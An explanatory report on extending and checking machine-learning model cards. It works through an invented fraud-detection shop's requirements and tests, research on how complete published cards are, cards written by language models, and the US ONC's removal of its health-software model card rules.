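The process can also return to an earlier step. If a model doesn't beat the baseline, the team checks whether anything on the card needs to change, then retrains. If the stakeholders are dissatisfied with the final report, they negotiate again. They may find that a requirement was unrealistic, that the model needs more work, or that the results have revealed a new requirement.

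The procedure doesn't address the fact that repeated testing makes it more likely that a candidate will pass by luck. Suppose a candidate's true fairness gap is exactly 0.5 percentage points. It has a 2.5% chance of passing because its whole 95% interval happens to lie below 0.5. If a team tests 20 such candidates independently, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The shop should therefore keep some payments that the model team never sees and use them only for the release test.

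### How a requirement becomes a test

In MLTE, a test case connects a requirement to the code that checks it. The *test_case* documentation lists six parts, shown here for the shop's latency limit.

| Part | Purpose | Latency test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names the test | Checkout p99 |
| Goal | Gives the reason for the test | Find out whether the fraud check fits into the checkout |
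| Scenario IDs | Point to the requirements on the Negotiation Card | Scenario 2 |
| Measurement | Produces a value | Send 270,000 payments at 50 a second and calculate the p99 |
| Validator | Holds the pass condition | At most 100 ms |
| Note | Adds anything else | Timing starts with the checkout's request |

The tester runs the measurement and saves the value, called evidence in MLTE, under the model's name and version. The validator then compares the evidence with the pass condition. For fairness, the shop's measurement returns the end of the 95% interval farther from zero, so a model passes only if its whole interval lies within the limit.

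The first version's specification contained no limits. The main change since then is that a test case keeps the pass condition next to the requirement's ID. The measurement is optional at first, so the two teams can agree on a pass condition before anyone writes the measurement code.

The limit still exists in two places, as text on the Negotiation Card and as a number in the validator. The code that runs the tests doesn't compare them. If the limit on the card is 100 milliseconds and a developer types 120 into the validator, a model with a p99 latency of 110 will pass. Someone from the product team should compare the two limits before the tests start.

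Teams should also choose a folder or database for MLTE to store evidence in. According to MLTE's guide, the tool stores everything in temporary memory by default, so the evidence is lost when the program stops. The version of the tool is also worth recording because it changes often. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists six releases between May 2025 and February 2026, and MLTE has since reached version 2.7.0.

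### Feedback from early users

The few published accounts of using MLTE are favourable. Brower-Sinning and colleagues received good reports from several modelling teams, and Lewis writes that the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, which helped to develop MLTE, uses it "with very positive feedback and results".

Neither source compares these teams with similar teams that worked without MLTE, so any benefit reported in the feedback may have come from the meetings alone. In February 2026, *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* still listed a user study of its attribute list within MLTE as future work.

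Lewis does propose a measure that would suit a comparison, the time between the government's decision that a system is ready and the day the system passes all its tests in the field. If early negotiation works, that time should shorten because fewer defects will appear late. The slides don't report any of these times.

Other researchers have started to adapt the method. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) builds on the Negotiation Card to specify how people should label data. This reuse suggests that researchers like the form, but it isn't evidence that the form improves models.

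### Three candidates

The invented shop's candidates had these results. The model team set each to decline 1.4% of legitimate payments overall, because any model can catch more fraud by declining more payments.

| Candidate (all values invented) | Fraud caught | p99 latency | Fairness gap, upper end of 95% interval | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 180 ms | 0.3 points | No, too slow |
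| B | 83% | 70 ms | 0.4 points | Yes |
| C | 85% | 60 ms | 0.9 points | No, gap too large |

Only candidate B meets both the 100-millisecond limit and the 0.5-percentage-point limit. Customer service has since written a phrase for the postcode, so all three candidates now provide three reasons with every decline.

The test data contained about 2,800 fraudulent payments, so each detection rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. B's lead over the 80% baseline is therefore probably real. The one-point difference between A and C could easily be due to chance, so detection rate alone is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

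### Why requirements conflict

Candidate A catches more fraud because it is a larger model, but the extra calculation it needs for each payment causes it to miss a limit. Candidate C catches more fraud because it relies heavily on the customer's postcode, but this also leads it to decline more honest customers from group B, so it misses a limit too.

*Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps* (Indykov, 2025) concludes that improving one quality usually affects others. The thesis combined literature reviews with interviews at four Swedish companies and ratings from ten academic experts. One of the reviews covered 96 papers on the effects of 16 design techniques.

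| Conflict | Usual reason | Example in the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and computing resources | Larger models need more calculation, time and energy | Candidate A |
| Accuracy and interpretability | People can follow only fairly simple models | The 12 rules that caught 78% of fraud |
| Accuracy and privacy | Protecting personal data removes useful information | Deleting old purchases makes unusual orders harder to recognise |
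| Explainability and privacy | A detailed reason can reveal personal data | A reason mentions another customer at the same address |

The last row comes from a different source, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), which notes that explainability can conflict with fairness and privacy or support them, and recommends assessing the three together.

A team can use Indykov's evidence to decide where to look for side effects, but not to predict how large they will be. The thesis recorded an effect if at least one source reported it, and marked it as positive, negative or mixed. A team that wants to know how much fraud detection it would lose by halving latency has to train and test a model at each latency.

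Some changes improve two qualities at once. The interviewed engineers used better input selection to improve both accuracy and fairness, and the experts rated a closely related technique as good for both. A candidate that misses a limit may therefore just need more work. Candidate C, for example, might lose very little accuracy if it stopped using the postcode.

Stakeholders can choose a compromise more easily when they see the options side by side. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) describes a method that plots accuracy, differences between groups and privacy protection together for this purpose. The shop can do the same with a small table. No candidate is better than another on every measure, but B catches more fraud than version 3.2 with the same latency and a smaller gap, so the shop has little reason to keep the old model.

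### Accepting B, paying for A or changing a limit

The shop could accept B. In every 100,000 payments, B would catch about 35 more fraudulent ones than version 3.2 and about 35 fewer than A.

It could also pay for more hardware for A. The queue calculation behind the earlier latency figures implies that A takes about 13.2 milliseconds per payment, compared with 8.6 for B. At 50 payments a second, one server would be busy 66% of the time. If two identical servers shared the payments, each would be busy 33% of the time, and the p99 would fall from 180 to about 91 milliseconds. Each payment would take as long to process as before but would spend much less time waiting.

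A second server costs another $1.80 an hour, which raises the cost at full load to the shop's limit of $0.02 per 1,000 payments. At night, when only one payment arrives each second, A would still catch about 1.2 more fraudulent payments an hour than B, so the second server would pay for itself if the average fraudulent payment cost the shop more than about $1.50. The separate server that computes the reasons for declines would also need roughly 50% more capacity, because it runs the model 1,000 times for each decline.

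A is therefore probably worth the money. But the 91 milliseconds come from a formula for a simple queue, which leaves out delays that real systems have. The shop also needs six weeks to set up and test the extra servers, while B is ready now.

The only other option is to change a limit. A would pass with a latency limit of 180 milliseconds, but the checkout's other steps need the extra time. C would pass with a fairness limit of 0.9 points. The shop would then allow up to 900 additional wrongful declines, instead of 500, for every 100,000 legitimate payments from group B. In return, C would catch about 23 more fraudulent payments than B per 100,000 payments overall. The head of payments rejects both changes.

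*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, found three patterns in how practitioners handle such conflicts. A few treated fairness as non-negotiable and extended deadlines for it. Others extended the deadline only for serious problems, or delivered on time and formally told their supervisors or customers about any remaining problems. A third group dealt with fairness only if the client explicitly required it.

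The third pattern is a good argument for a written fairness limit, since without one these practitioners would do nothing. Under the second, the shop could release C with a warning. That is more honest than releasing it without one, but the customers whose payments the model declines would not be the people reading the warning.

### The shop's card entries

The shop releases B as version 4.0 and records the following.

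| Requirement (all values invented) | Required value | Measured value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud caught | More than 80% | 83% (81.6 to 84.4) | Met |
| p99 latency at 50 payments/s | At most 100 ms | 70 ms | Met |
| Gap in wrongly declined payments | Between −0.5 and 0.5 points | 0.31 points (0.22 to 0.40) | Met |
| Declines with three stated reasons | 100% | 100% | Met |
| Verdict changes when ordinary values replace the named inputs | At least 90% | 94% | Met |
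| Same three reasons with a new seed | At least 95% | 96% | Met |
| Cost per 1,000 payments | At most $0.02 | $0.01 | Met |
| Additional fraudulent payments released by reviewers with reasons | At most 2 points | – | Not tested for version 4.0 |

| Decision record | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Decision and date | Release candidate B as version 4.0; 3 December 2026 |
| Agreed by | Head of payments, lead data scientist, head of customer service |
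| Limits agreed | September 2026, before anyone tested a candidate |
| Candidate A | Rejected for now: p99 of 180 ms on one server; test on two servers by 31 January 2027 |
| Candidate C | Rejected: gap of up to 0.9 points; model team to retrain it without the postcode |
| Latency limit of 180 ms | Rejected: the other checkout steps need the time |
| Fairness limit of 0.9 points | Rejected: too many additional wrongful declines in group B |
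| Exception | Release before the reviewer test; head of customer service to complete it by March 2027 |

The rejected options take up four rows, but listing them saves work later. Somebody will probably suggest a slower and more accurate model again next year, and they can see from the record that the obstacle was one server's capacity, which may no longer apply.

### What to test again after a change

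Test results apply to the version and setup that the team tested. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, warns that rapid changes in configuration and the complex influence of training data make it hard to generalise from particular tests. But repeating every test after every change would be expensive and often unnecessary.

| Change | What to test again | What the team can usually keep |
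|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Fraud caught, fairness, the automated tests of the reasons, and a short latency test | The limits |
| New hardware or serving software | Latency, throughput, memory, cost and energy; verdicts on stored payments | Fraud and fairness results, if all the verdicts stay the same |
| New use | Everything, after a new negotiation | Some of the test code |
| New limit, same model and setup | Nothing; compare the stored result with the new limit | All measured values |

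Retraining can shift errors from one group to another while the overall figures stay the same. Suppose a retrained version of model B still wrongly declines 1.4% of legitimate payments overall, but the rate is now 1.0% in group A and 1.8% in group B, which are equally large. The shop would miss this gap of 0.8 percentage points if it checked only the overall rate. It therefore has to repeat the fairness test after retraining, even when fraud detection and total declines look much the same as before.

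Changing the hardware mostly affects speed, but it can change verdicts if the new machine uses different numerical precision. The shop can run the old and new setups on the same stored payments. If the verdicts are identical, the fraud and fairness results still hold. Otherwise, the tester has to recalculate them.

New limits must be set before the model is put to a new use. At the shop's tills, the latency limit is 50 milliseconds, and no reviewer has time to read three reasons while the customer stands at the counter. Some of the checkout's requirements make no sense there, and the till staff may have others that nobody has written down.

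MLTE makes it easier to repeat tests because it stores the test code and the evidence. If the team gives a retrained model a new version number, MLTE won't find the old evidence under that number, so the team has to run the tests again. A developer who forgets to change the number could approve the new model based on the old model's results.

Results can also become outdated when the model hasn't changed, because fraudsters change their tactics. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* assumes that every system with a machine-learning model has a monitoring component, which raises an alert when a measured value reaches a set threshold. The shop has to choose values it can observe quickly, since customers may take months to report fraud. It could monitor the share of payments declined in each group and the share of declines that customers contest. A sudden change in either would be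 a reason to repeat the full tests early.

### Common failures

The most tempting mistake is to set a limit after seeing the results. If the shop had seen C's results before choosing a fairness limit, people who liked the 85% detection rate might well have found a gap of 1.0 points reasonable, even if they were acting in good faith.

MLTE rightly allows teams to correct unrealistic requirements later, but whoever proposes a change should be able to justify it without mentioning the candidate's result. For example, a team could relax the latency limit because the bank now authorises payments 80 milliseconds faster, but not because candidate A is excellent in other respects. The record should keep the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change.

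Requirements without an owner tend to go out of date. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) includes checks for an assigned owner, monitoring and known latency requirements. That owner is a team responsible for the whole system, but each requirement needs a more specific owner, because the people who understand the checkout may know nothing about the reviewers. MLTE can record who created or edited a document, but that person may only have taken notes at the meeting. The shop assigns each limit to a job title, so that responsibility passes to the next person in the job.

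Untested requirements are easy to miss in a long table of successful results. MLTE's *test_suite_validator*, the part of the tool that checks the evidence, stops with an error if a test with an automatic pass condition has no evidence, but it doesn't check whether every requirement on the Negotiation Card has a test. It also raises no error for missing evidence from tests that a person will judge later, such as the shop's reviewer test, so these can remain undone for months. The shop marks the reviewer test's row on its card "Not tested", because a reader could mistake an empty cell for a pass, and puts a name and a date in the decision record.

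## Checking whether a model card is complete and accurate

The invented shop knows how far it can trust its own card, because its staff ran the tests. A supplier's card, or one attached to a free model on Hugging Face, is harder to judge. It may omit something the reader needs or contain errors. Readers can find omissions by comparing the card with a list of expected entries, as most studies of published cards have done. Finding errors takes far more work, because readers have to compare the card with the model itself or with records of its tests. As a result, researchers know much less about how accurate cards are than about how complete they are.

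### What published cards contain

Popular models tend to have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cards of 66,909 models on Hugging Face. The median card had 451 words among the most-downloaded 10% of models and 234 words among the bottom 80%. The two groups overlap a great deal, and a random card from the popular group is longer than a random card from the other group only about 65% of the time. The study also left out models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed the earlier filters, so even its less popular models are better known than most.

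A word count can't distinguish an explanation of a model's limits from installation instructions, so Wu and colleagues looked more closely at 18 popular cards. They found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. With so few cards, the true share could be between 44% and 84%. The 18 cards were also more than twice as long as the typical popular card.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for safety content in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The researchers also counted keywords based on a US government list of AI risks. The cards of 183 models contained a keyword from the category that covers harmful bias. Keyword counts varied much more with the developer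 than with the number of downloads, which explained less than 1% of the variation. Cards from Meta and Google contained many keywords, while cards for the Qwen models contained few.

These two results are compatible because Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with each other, while Wu and colleagues compared popular models with much less popular ones. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that completeness rose with popularity across 123,013 cards. But a product team usually chooses among well-known models, where a high download count is no evidence of a thorough card.

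A weakness of keyword counts is that "We did not test for bias" and a full table of error rates can both count as a mention of bias. Some matches may also be accidental. More than half of the 500 models matched a keyword about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, which seems high for a list of general-purpose downloads. When Chae and colleagues examined the safety sections, they often found only broad warnings that a model might produce harmful content, without a test or the conditions under which the model failed.

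Puhlfürß and colleagues checked fewer cards, ten in total, against a much more detailed list of 43 requirements. They derived the requirements from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation formats, three earlier studies and the cards themselves, and grouped them under reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

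All ten cards described the quality of the data, the process or the results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None explained how the developers would keep the model accurate over time. The developers focused on capabilities and reliability and tended to overlook explainability, fairness and users' autonomy.

Because half of the cards were recommended, these gaps are probably at least as large in other cards. But ten cards are too few to show that an entry never appears. If an entry is missing from all ten randomly chosen cards, up to 26% of all such cards could still contain it (at 95% confidence).

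Older studies found similar gaps. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards and found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. A year earlier, Bhat and colleagues had checked 132 documents, 30 of which didn't claim to be model cards, for 22 kinds of information. Eighteen of the 22 appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents described situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% included some discussion of ethics or bias, but fewer than 10% supported that discussion with a measurement.

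The difference between 35% with any discussion of ethics in 2023 and 75% with safety fields in 2026 may not reflect progress, because the studies sampled different models and counted different things.

Bhat and colleagues wanted to judge how well each document covered a topic, but their raters disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether the topic appeared. Large studies generally face the same choice, so a high count of topics covered doesn't mean that the entries are useful. One company's card addressed ethics by stating that the developers had left demographic data out of the model. This doesn't show that the model is fair, because other data can reveal the same characteristics. By contrast, a buyer can use a few photographs to check each warning in NVIDIA's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images. NVIDIA warns that the model may fail on objects smaller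 than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark scenes.

### Whether more fields lead to more information

Adding a heading to a template takes little effort, and Hugging Face has tried something similar with its "Model Card" label and a tutorial on writing cards. Bhat and colleagues sampled 50 of the site's cards. On average, the cards contained about as much information as model descriptions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, written by developers who had never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

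Even long cards have large gaps. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 cards of at least 1,000 words from the most popular models on Hugging Face. They used a language model to sort the text into one standard template, corrected the result by hand, and counted the sections that stayed empty.

| Section of the template | Empty in how many of 48 cards |
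|---|---|
| Main intended uses | 0 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 |
| Results for single factors, such as age | 14 |
| Factors that the developers tested | 27 |
| Hardware needed to run the model in a product | 28 |
| Results for combinations of factors | 44 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 |

Some blank entries in a model card are reasonable. A model that writes stories, for example, has no decision threshold. But a reader can't tell from a blank whether the entry doesn't apply, nobody ran the test, or the developer preferred not to publish the result. A field with those three options would be more informative than another blank heading.

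When there is nothing to put in a field, it also tends to get filler. Toma and colleagues instructed the language model to write "Not available" wherever a card contained nothing suitable, but it added text that wasn't in the original to the ethics section of 15 cards. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of what the section should contain. A developer who has to complete a form before a deadline could easily do the same.

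The extra headings in a longer template therefore add information only if somebody has it to enter. None of these studies tested the effect directly by giving similar developers templates of different lengths. For the invented shop, the useful fields are the limits it has agreed on and the test conditions for each.

### Prompting developers while they write

Developers may write better cards if a tool reminds them while they are building the model. Bhat and colleagues tested this idea with DocML, an add-on for the computational notebooks in which data scientists mix code, results and notes. DocML shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and points out empty sections when the user exports the card. It also connects sections to the code they describe, so someone reading about data cleaning can jump to the lines that clean the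 data.

The researchers randomly assigned 16 people who had used notebooks to work with or without DocML. All participants learned about model cards, then received a notebook and an incomplete card for two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose one of two models and completed its documentation. In the second, they built a new model from different inputs and updated the card. The researchers didn't tell participants that they had planted three mistakes in the card's descriptions of the software library, training settings and data.

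| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| People who left the notebook and the card inconsistent in the first task | 2 | 6 |
| Planted mistakes corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The ethics result is encouraging but weak. Three of the 16 participants wrote about ethics, all of them in the DocML group, but this would happen by chance 10% of the time if DocML had no effect. Because of a technical fault, one of the three had no access to the tool until the end of the second task. The ethics entries were also short, and two of the three participants mainly noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs.

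DocML did not improve accuracy. Both groups missed more than half of the planted mistakes, even though the participants with DocML could find the relevant code more easily. A prompt can remind a developer to write about fairness, and a link can show where a number came from, but somebody still has to check the number against its source. The invented shop could automate much of that checking by having software copy measured values into the card directly from its stored test results.

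### Why organisations leave gaps

The developer does the work of writing a good card, but other people get most of the benefit. Bhat and colleagues conclude that development teams often sacrifice documentation for more pressing concerns, such as reaching the market quickly. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards on the site on behalf of the models' developers. Participants in the experiment complained that data scientists lack the mature documentation tools that other programmers have.

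A developer can also lose customers by publishing a candid card. A developer that reports a fairness gap of 0.4 percentage points may look worse than a competitor that reports nothing, unless buyers treat a missing result as a bad sign.

The wish for more downloads does little to make developers complete their model cards. Wu and colleagues found that popular models tended to have longer cards, code examples, and links to papers and code. They warn that these features may not cause the popularity, but a developer who wants more users would reasonably start with a code example and might never add error rates for different groups.

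Rules and habits within an organisation seem to matter more. Chae and colleagues found that cards from the same developer resembled each other, regardless of the models' popularity. In the 2023 study, cards from companies and from developers who had chosen the format themselves were more complete than those on Hugging Face, perhaps because their writers were explicitly required or personally motivated to complete them. These explanations come mostly from reading finished cards, and interviews with the people who left sections empty would be better evidence.

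A paying customer has more influence than someone who downloads a free model. The hypothetical shop can make the missing test results a condition of purchase, and legal duties may give some other readers similar influence.

### Cards written by language models

Language models can write a card from a project's files, which removes much of the work. Toma and colleagues tested this with the same 48 models. They deleted the existing cards and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, along with the research paper if there was one. Gemini had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where it found none.

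Of the 48 new cards, 26 contained no mistakes, and the other 22 each had one to three incorrect sections. Language models counted the mistakes, and the result is good if they counted correctly. One of the two main judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the cards. The judges saw only the files that each card cited, and the researchers didn't check the reported mistakes by hand because that would have taken too much expertise and time.

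About 60% of the mistakes were mismatches between a statement and its cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were guesses that no source supported. Sometimes the sources disagreed. The new card for Whisper, a speech recogniser, lists 80 frequency channels for the model's input and cites the paper, but the configuration file for that version of the model specifies 128. A reader who checked only the citation would have approved the wrong number.

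Toma and colleagues also compared the new cards with the originals by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average similarity was 0.9, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. But the highest-scoring sections included decision thresholds and results for combinations of factors, which were mostly empty in both versions. Two cards can score as similar because both lack the same information, such as a fairness result.

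Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *MetaGAI*, a much larger test for generated cards, with 2,541 entries about models and datasets. For each entry, they collected a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Three small language models drafted a reference card from all three sources, and larger ones edited the drafts. Ten language models, two of which had also helped prepare the reference cards, then wrote the card from the paper alone.

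The researchers measured completeness as the share of the reference card's filled fields that the new card also filled. Three language models also rated the text quality of 500 entries from 1 to 5. The top model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged 4.55 for model cards but left out 21% of the fields. It may have had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to select the evidence for the reference cards.

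Omissions hardly lower the quality ratings. GPT-5-Mini filled only 22% of the fields in its model cards and still scored 4.28. The judges were also inconsistent. In a check on 100 entries, two human experts agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44), and one of the three judges hardly agreed with the first expert at all (0.09).

The three models that drafted the reference cards agreed unusually well on ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of evidence, which led the models to produce similar placeholder text. Agreement between AI-written descriptions therefore does not confirm that any of them is true.

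*AdaQE-CG*, by largely the same group, goes further in filling gaps. If a model's own documents don't cover a topic, the method looks for similar models with good cards and writes an entry based on theirs. It may transfer intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations, but never details such as the developer's name. Human and language model ratings of the results disagreed. The scores shown here are averages for model cards, out of 5.

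| Judge | Cards prepared by people | Cards generated by AdaQE-CG |
|---|---|---|
| First group of students | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| Second group of students | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.33 | 4.46 |

Both groups of students preferred the cards people had prepared, while both language models slightly preferred the generated ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the students gave more weight to depth of explanation and practical use. A company that uses one language model to write its cards and another to approve them could easily miss problems that a person would notice.

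Suppose the invented shop generated its card this way, and the card for another company's fraud model listed more wrongful declines for frequent travelers as a weakness. The shop's card might repeat this. The claim would be plausible and might be true, but nobody would have tested it on the shop's model. Leaving the field blank would be less misleading, because a reader would probably take the claim for a finding and might conclude that the shop had looked for other weaknesses too.

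The language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer copying mistakes, but they still can't supply results for tests that nobody ran. The *MetaGAI* paper recommends treating generated cards as drafts that people must review. A team can safely let a language model write the general description, as long as software copies the measured values from the test records and untested entries stay marked "Not tested".

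### Checking a supplier's card

Suppose a supplier offers the invented shop a different fraud model. The card gives a latency of 40 milliseconds, a fairness gap of 0.1 percentage points and "three reasons for every decline". All three entries look better than the shop's own or just as good. Before comparing them, the shop should take these steps:

1. Check that the card names the version on offer and that the tests took place after its last retraining.
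2. Ask for the test behind each number, including the data, the number of cases and the conditions. If the supplier can't provide it, treat the entry as untested.
3. Recalculate whatever the supplied figures allow.
4. Repeat a small part of each test on the shop's own payments and machines.
5. Search for distinctive sentences about limitations in the cards of similar models. If they appear there word for word, ask what the supplier tested.

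The third step alone casts doubt on the fairness entry. The supplier says it tested 2,000 legitimate payments from each group and that the model wrongly declined 28 in one group and 30 in the other. The gap is indeed 0.1 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 points. The shop's limit is 0.5 points in either direction, so the test doesn't show whether the model meets it.

| Entry | Quick check | Signs of an empty entry |
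|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Recalculate the gap and its interval from the counts for each group | No named groups or counts; "evaluated for bias"; only a general benchmark score; a statement that the developers removed demographic data |
| Explainability | For 20 declined payments, replace the inputs named as reasons with ordinary values and count how many verdicts change | Only the name of a method, such as LIME; no stated recipient; the same reasons for nearly every decline |
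| Latency | Send 1,000 requests at the expected load and count those that take longer than the limit | "Real-time"; a single number without a percentile, load or hardware; no statement of where timing starts and ends |

These small tests can expose a false claim, but passing them doesn't confirm the claim. If the p99 latency is exactly 100 milliseconds, about ten of the 1,000 requests will exceed it. Seventeen or more slow requests would occur less than 3% of the time, as long as slow requests are independent of each other. If replacing the named inputs changes the verdict for 90% of declines, five or more unchanged verdicts out of 20 would occur only about 4% of the time. A result that bad justifies asking the supplier for an explanation. If the result is better, the shop can go on to the full tests it would run on its own model.

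## Where law asks for the extra fields

A buyer who wants the test results behind a supplier's card has to persuade the supplier to share them, unless a law requires it. The United States had such a law for health software but decided in October 2026 to abolish it, less than two years after it began to apply. The European Union has kept its documentation duties for AI but postponed many of them.

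A legal duty can concern either column of an extended card. The law can require a developer to report a measured value, which is a disclosure duty, or to meet a required one, which is a performance duty. If a law made the invented shop publish the p99 latency of its fraud model, a model with a p99 of 10 seconds would comply as long as the shop published that figure. If the law instead set a limit of 100 milliseconds, the slow model would be illegal, and a shop with a fast one might not have to publish anything.

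### Source attributes in American health software

Hospitals keep patient records in software that often includes predictive tools, such as alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for this software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the programme as voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. Hospitals also rely on certification to take part in some Medicare programmes, so few developers could do without certification.

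ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the conditions for certification. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These attributes soon became known as model cards.

| Group | What the developer had to supply |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer; source of funding; what the tool outputs; whether this is a prediction, a recommendation or something else |
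| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users; the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | Uses to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development | Which patients' data the developer included or excluded; whether the inputs include characteristics such as race, sex or age; how representative the data are; how relevant they are to the place of use |
| Fairness process | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it managed or reduced bias |
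| External validation | Where somebody tested validity and fairness on outside data; who ran the tests; whom the data represent; how the tests worked |
| Measured performance | Validity and fairness on data from the training source; validity and fairness on outside data; references to studies of patients' outcomes |
| Maintenance | How and how often the developer monitors validity and fairness; validity and fairness on local data |
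| Updates | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems with validity or fairness |

None of the 31 attributes covers latency, computing resources or the reasons for a single prediction. A hospital could therefore have a complete card for its sepsis alert and still not know why the alert went off for a particular patient. A separate duty to manage risks came closest to requiring explanation. Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule* lists "intelligibility" among the eight kinds of risk that developers had to analyse and reduce.

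The rule gave fairness far more space than most voluntary formats do, but it specified no fairness measure and set no limit on gaps between groups. A developer could report a large gap between two groups of patients and keep its certificate. The software could also show that no information was available for external validation or for results on local data. This is more honest than a blank field, but it meant that a tool could have a compliant card even if nobody had tested it outside the hospital where it was trained.

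### ONC's reasons for removing them

In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5. According to ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and change another to "fully remove" the model card requirements.

The reasons were both political and practical. HTI-1 had cited an executive order on AI safety that the president revoked in January 2025, and a new order required agencies to review what they had done under the old one. Developers had also told ONC that the cards were expensive to produce and that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them while treating patients.

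ONC said it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. In 2024, it had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing.

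The evidence behind this claim is thin. ONC based the point about clinicians on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents developers of electronic health records. Those developers had been supplying the cards for less than four months and bore the cost. The letter may well be right about busy clinicians, but it does not measure how often anyone opened a card. The proposal also cites a lack of evidence of benefits, but it describes no survey of hospitals or method of searching the literature.

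Hospitals also rarely publish articles about software they decided not to buy. To use invented figures, if 120 hospitals rejected a tool in 2025 because of its card, and one such decision in 200 led to a publication within the year, there would still be a 55% chance of finding no publications. ONC could have learned more by asking a sample of hospitals for their purchasing records, or by asking developers how often users opened the cards.

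The $3 billion was a forecast. Supporters of the cards had no better evidence, since nobody had measured the benefit when ONC introduced the rule.

The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss. HTI-1 applied to developers of certified software but not to the many technology companies that sell similar tools outside the programme. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable". The complaint supports extending the rule to all developers as much as it supports dropping it, but ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat all these products alike.

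### Replies in the public comments

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which has more than 6,000 members working with health data, opposed the removal. In its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026), AMIA called the removal premature after less than a year of experience and asked ONC which literature review or evaluation method it had used. AMIA conceded that there was too little evidence to tell how well the cards worked, and wanted ONC to keep them until that could be determined.

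AMIA also argued that ONC had misjudged who reads the cards. It said health systems use them to evaluate a tool before any clinician sees it, and then advise staff on how to use the tool. This seems right, and product teams would use an extended card in a similar way. The invented shop's checkout staff will never look up the fraud model's p99 latency, but somebody has to review it before release. ONC's claim did mention administrators, so AMIA's argument doesn't refute it, but the argument does make the developers' report about clinicians much less relevant.

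AMIA pointed out that developers had already done the work of meeting the requirements and only maintenance remained. Removing the rule therefore saves less than never introducing it would have. Maintenance still costs something, because each retraining can make the figures on a card obsolete.

AMIA's evidence of demand is weaker. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said that information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored was useful, and 72% said the same of validation data. But people readily call information useful when they don't have to give anything up for it. AMIA acknowledged that physicians might not always look at the information, although they would be more likely to distrust a tool that withheld it.

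According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. That shows how the commenters felt, but not whether the cards improved anyone's care.

### The final rule

On 26 October 2026, ONC published the final rule that ends the model card requirements. It takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. GAO, Congress's audit office, confirms these dates in its report *Department of Health and Human Services*. As of early December 2026, the requirements still formally apply for about three more weeks.

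The rule is milder than the proposal in other respects. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact. ONC dropped 20 of its 34 planned removals, but one of the seven revisions still ended the model card requirements, the risk management requirement and the duty to keep the attributes up to date. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the rule in general terms, without mentioning model cards.

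The estimated savings of $1.55 billion are the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. They cover the whole rule, so they don't show what the cards cost.

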